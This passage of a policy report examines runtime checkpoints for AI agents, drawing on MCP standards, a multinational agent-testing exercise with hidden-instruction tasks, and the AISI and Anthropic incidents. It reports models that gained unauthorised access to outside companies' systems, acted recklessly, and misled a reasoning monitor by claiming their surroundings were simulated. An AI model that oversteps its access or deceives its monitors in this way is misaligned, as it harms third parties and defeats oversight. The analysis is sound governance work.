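Developers have adopted some technical standards quickly without any government requiring them to. In November 2024 Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect AI models to tools and data. Its rivals OpenAI and Google adopted it in 2025, and that December Anthropic handed it to a new foundation it had set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block. Each developer wanted its models to work with as much software as possible. If an identity check or a log format became a standard part of such a protocol, it would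 reach hospitals and online shops as easily as banks.

In February 2026 NIST, the American standards agency, started an initiative on AI agents that covers their identity and security. ISO's AI committee, in which Singapore takes part, has been developing a standard for AI system logs. MAS's planned protocol for verifying customers' agents could contribute ideas to this work, although the card networks have their own versions.

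However, a protocol can make a safeguard possible without requiring anyone to use it. The 2025 versions of the Model Context Protocol make authorisation optional. They recommend, but do not require, that a person be able to refuse an agent's use of a tool.

Identity checks also work only where someone asks for identification. A bank has good reason to ask which agent is sending a payment and on whose behalf, but most websites let in any visitor, so an agent that reaches one by accident during a test does not need to present a credential.

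### Singapore's part in joint tests

Governments have also begun to test agents together. Singapore belongs to a network of ten public AI institutes, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which changed its name and mandate after a meeting in December 2025, as CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* reports.

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the network's largest test so far. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the part on cybersecurity. In Singapore's part, two unnamed models acted as agents with simulated tools. Both attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent but exposed the agent to a hidden instruction to send the user's money or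 private data to a third party.

The larger model passed about 46 percent of the tasks on average and the smaller one about 23 percent. These rates understate how safe the models were, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or couldn't complete it. The testers ran each task only once per model and language. They also deliberately gave the agents few guardrails, so the results don't show how a bank's agent would behave behind a checkpoint.

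The exercise also tested whether AI models can judge agents' behaviour. Two other models marked the results, and human reviewers checked them. Depending on the language, one judge disagreed with the humans on 15 to 36 percent of tasks and the other on 23 to 41 percent. When they disagreed, the judges were usually too lenient. In one task, a user asked the agent to move money from stolen accounts to a personal account, and both judges rated the request harmless. Newer models may well do better, but the result is a warning for any bank that plans to have one AI system approve another's actions.

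Developers can ignore all of this. The exercise named no models and set no standard for them to meet, because its purpose was to improve testing methods. The participants came from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and Britain. Neither of the two governments with the most power over the strongest developers took part. The United States belongs to the network but did not join the exercise, and China is not a member.

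Anyone who can require tests could still use the network's methods. The network completed its first guidance for independent evaluators in July 2026, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). Singapore's institute published advice on testing complete AI systems rather than models alone. Testing the complete system would show whether a runtime safeguard works. The network plans to focus particularly on agents next.

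Tests can also risk causing the harm they are meant to prevent. That same month, AI agents that AISI was testing acted against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters. It found no evidence of real-world harm. It discovered the problem through general security monitoring because it had no system for monitoring the test live, and it is now adding one.

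### Would a checkpoint have stopped Claude?

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three similar incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems, and it later found a fourth. Each happened during a cybersecurity test in an environment that an outside partner had built. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released products were off, as is usual in such tests.

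Nobody stopped the models at the time. The first of the four incidents happened in January, and Anthropic found it in August. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company contacted the organisations affected by the first three, and the two it could reach had not noticed anything.

Financial rules would not have applied, because the tests involved no bank or payment. But SAFR's methods could have helped, as the table shows. The incident details come from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

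| SAFR method | What it would have done in the tests |
|---|---|
| Register of agents | Very little, since the testers knew which model they were running |
| Rules on permitted actions | Refused contact with any system outside an approved list, but someone would have had to write the list, and the models' instructions did not say which systems were off limits |
| The agent's own reasons | Possibly misled the checkpoint, because the models often said that everything was simulated |
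| Referral to a person | Given someone a chance to intervene in runs that lasted 10 to 34 hours |
| Independent log | Helped investigators afterwards, but Anthropic already had transcripts that nobody had reviewed closely enough |

A list of permitted systems would have been the most useful because, like a bank's list of approved payees, it doesn't depend on the model's judgment.

Anthropic later tested whether its monitors would have caught the incidents. Its new live monitors, which can block an action, reliably caught this kind of behaviour. Another set, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the incident that worried Anthropic most. The model, Mythos 5, had argued that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor accepted this. A bank's checkpoint could fail in the same way if it relied on an agent's explanation of a payment. Anthropic was testing its own monitors on incidents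 it already knew about, so the results may be too favourable.

Anthropic also became less confident that better isolation would be enough. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures than model failures. By September it had concluded that the models acted recklessly and disregarded evidence that the systems were real. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time.

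By the end of August Anthropic had installed its own checkpoint. It detects when a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access, blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Anthropic also asked every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to commit to monitoring them live. So a runtime requirement did reach an AI developer, which passed it on to its partners.

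Anthropic's checkpoint looks quite like SAFR, which appeared eight weeks earlier, but there is no sign that Anthropic borrowed from it, and the incidents are enough to explain the checkpoint. They also show how quickly a company can act when it is alarmed, though Anthropic could remove the checkpoint just as quickly. Outsiders also depend largely on Anthropic's own account of how well the checkpoint works. An investigation of the incidents by METR, an independent evaluator with access to transcripts and staff, should reduce that dependence.

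### What the large jurisdictions require

Four laws in large jurisdictions bind the leading developers or soon will. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026) reports that since 2 August the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models and restrict their sale. It can also fine a provider up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) covers the laws in New York and California, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the audits Illinois will require.

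| Law | When it applies | Main duties of the largest developers | Does it require checks at runtime? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Commission powers over general-purpose models since August 2026 | Test models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents | No check on each action, though separate rules for high-risk uses, such as credit scoring, require automatic logs and a way for people to stop the system |
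| California SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers | No |
| New York RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | From January 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 | No |

The American laws mostly require developers to describe their precautions and report what goes wrong. Even the reporting duty may not have covered the Claude incidents, because California counts a loss of control over a model as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury, and Anthropic reported no deaths or injuries.

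The EU's position is less clear. Reuters (2026) relayed a report that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026) reports that some lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption protects such tests. But the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Anthropic intended a simulation, but its models reached real companies, so there is an argument both for and against applying the exemption.

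These laws could crowd out voluntary standards if developers did only what the laws required. The little evidence from 2026 suggests otherwise. Anthropic built its checkpoint while California's law was in force, although that law didn't require one. But Anthropic had just had a serious failure, so its behaviour may not be typical.

The laws also create a need for detailed standards. California requires a developer's framework to describe how it incorporates national and international standards and industry best practice. If ISO published a standard for runtime checks, a large developer would have to address it. Auditors in Illinois will also need criteria to audit against. If they use only the developer's own framework, a developer that promises little will pass easily, as with Malta's certificates.

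The EU has already turned one voluntary financial framework, TIBER-EU, into law by basing its cyberattack tests on it. But legislators writing rules for AI developers are more likely to adopt text from NIST or ISO than from MAS. Singapore would probably have more influence by helping to draft an ISO standard than by asking California to consider SAFR.

### Copying institutions from finance

Some proposals would copy the institutions that spread financial rules. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes an international body that would certify countries rather than companies. A country would qualify if it enforced minimum standards on its own AI developers. Certified countries would ban imports of products that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries advanced chips. The proposal draws on the FATF, which lists countries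 with weak rules against money laundering, and on the international bodies for aviation and shipping.

The plan would work well against a small country that tried to attract developers with lax rules. It would be much harder to use against the United States or China, because the countries imposing the ban would lose access to many of the best models. Similarly, the FATF has never grey-listed the United States. A certificate based on national rules also wouldn't reveal that one test environment had an open internet connection, so inspectors would need to see the safeguards working.

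In *The AI Power Paradox* (2023), Bremmer and Suleyman proposed a body for AI modelled partly on the Financial Stability Board (FSB). The FSB's 2026 practices suggest that such a body might quickly agree to recommend that developers monitor their agents, but leave the recommendation optional and not specify how to follow it.

Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* asks whether frontier AI needs something like FINRA, the private body that writes and enforces rules for American brokers. The law requires most brokerage firms that deal with the American public to belong to FINRA. Without a similar law, an AI version would have no authority over a developer that chose not to join.

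### A treaty or something faster

The case for a treaty is strongest for tests that developers run in private. A bank wants its agent's payments checked because it may lose money if one goes wrong. When a developer tests an unreleased model, some of the harm may fall on strangers, and a checkpoint that interrupts the test slows the developer down. A company that fears falling behind its rivals has a reason to relax the checks, and under voluntary rules it can't be sure the others won't do the same. Anthropic supports a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for coordinating the pace of AI development. A treaty that included the United States and China could provide verification that a contract or a Singaporean white paper can't.

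Soft law is much faster than a treaty, however. The FSB took four months to turn a draft into a final text, and Anthropic had its checkpoint running about five weeks after it found the first incidents. A treaty would probably take years to negotiate and ratify, and drafters would struggle to decide what to require while the safety institutes are still working out how to test agents. A detailed rule could also become outdated quickly. AISI admits that it did not reconsider its policy on internet access soon enough as models improved, even though it could have changed that policy without asking another government.

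A treaty also needs the consent of the two governments that would give up the most freedom by signing it. Until they agree, national law is a more realistic way to make runtime checks compulsory. A statute could require developers to be able to block an agent's action before it takes effect, both in tests and in products. It could leave the technical details to a standard that experts can revise. Illinois would be a good place to try this, since its auditors could ask developers to demonstrate the block.
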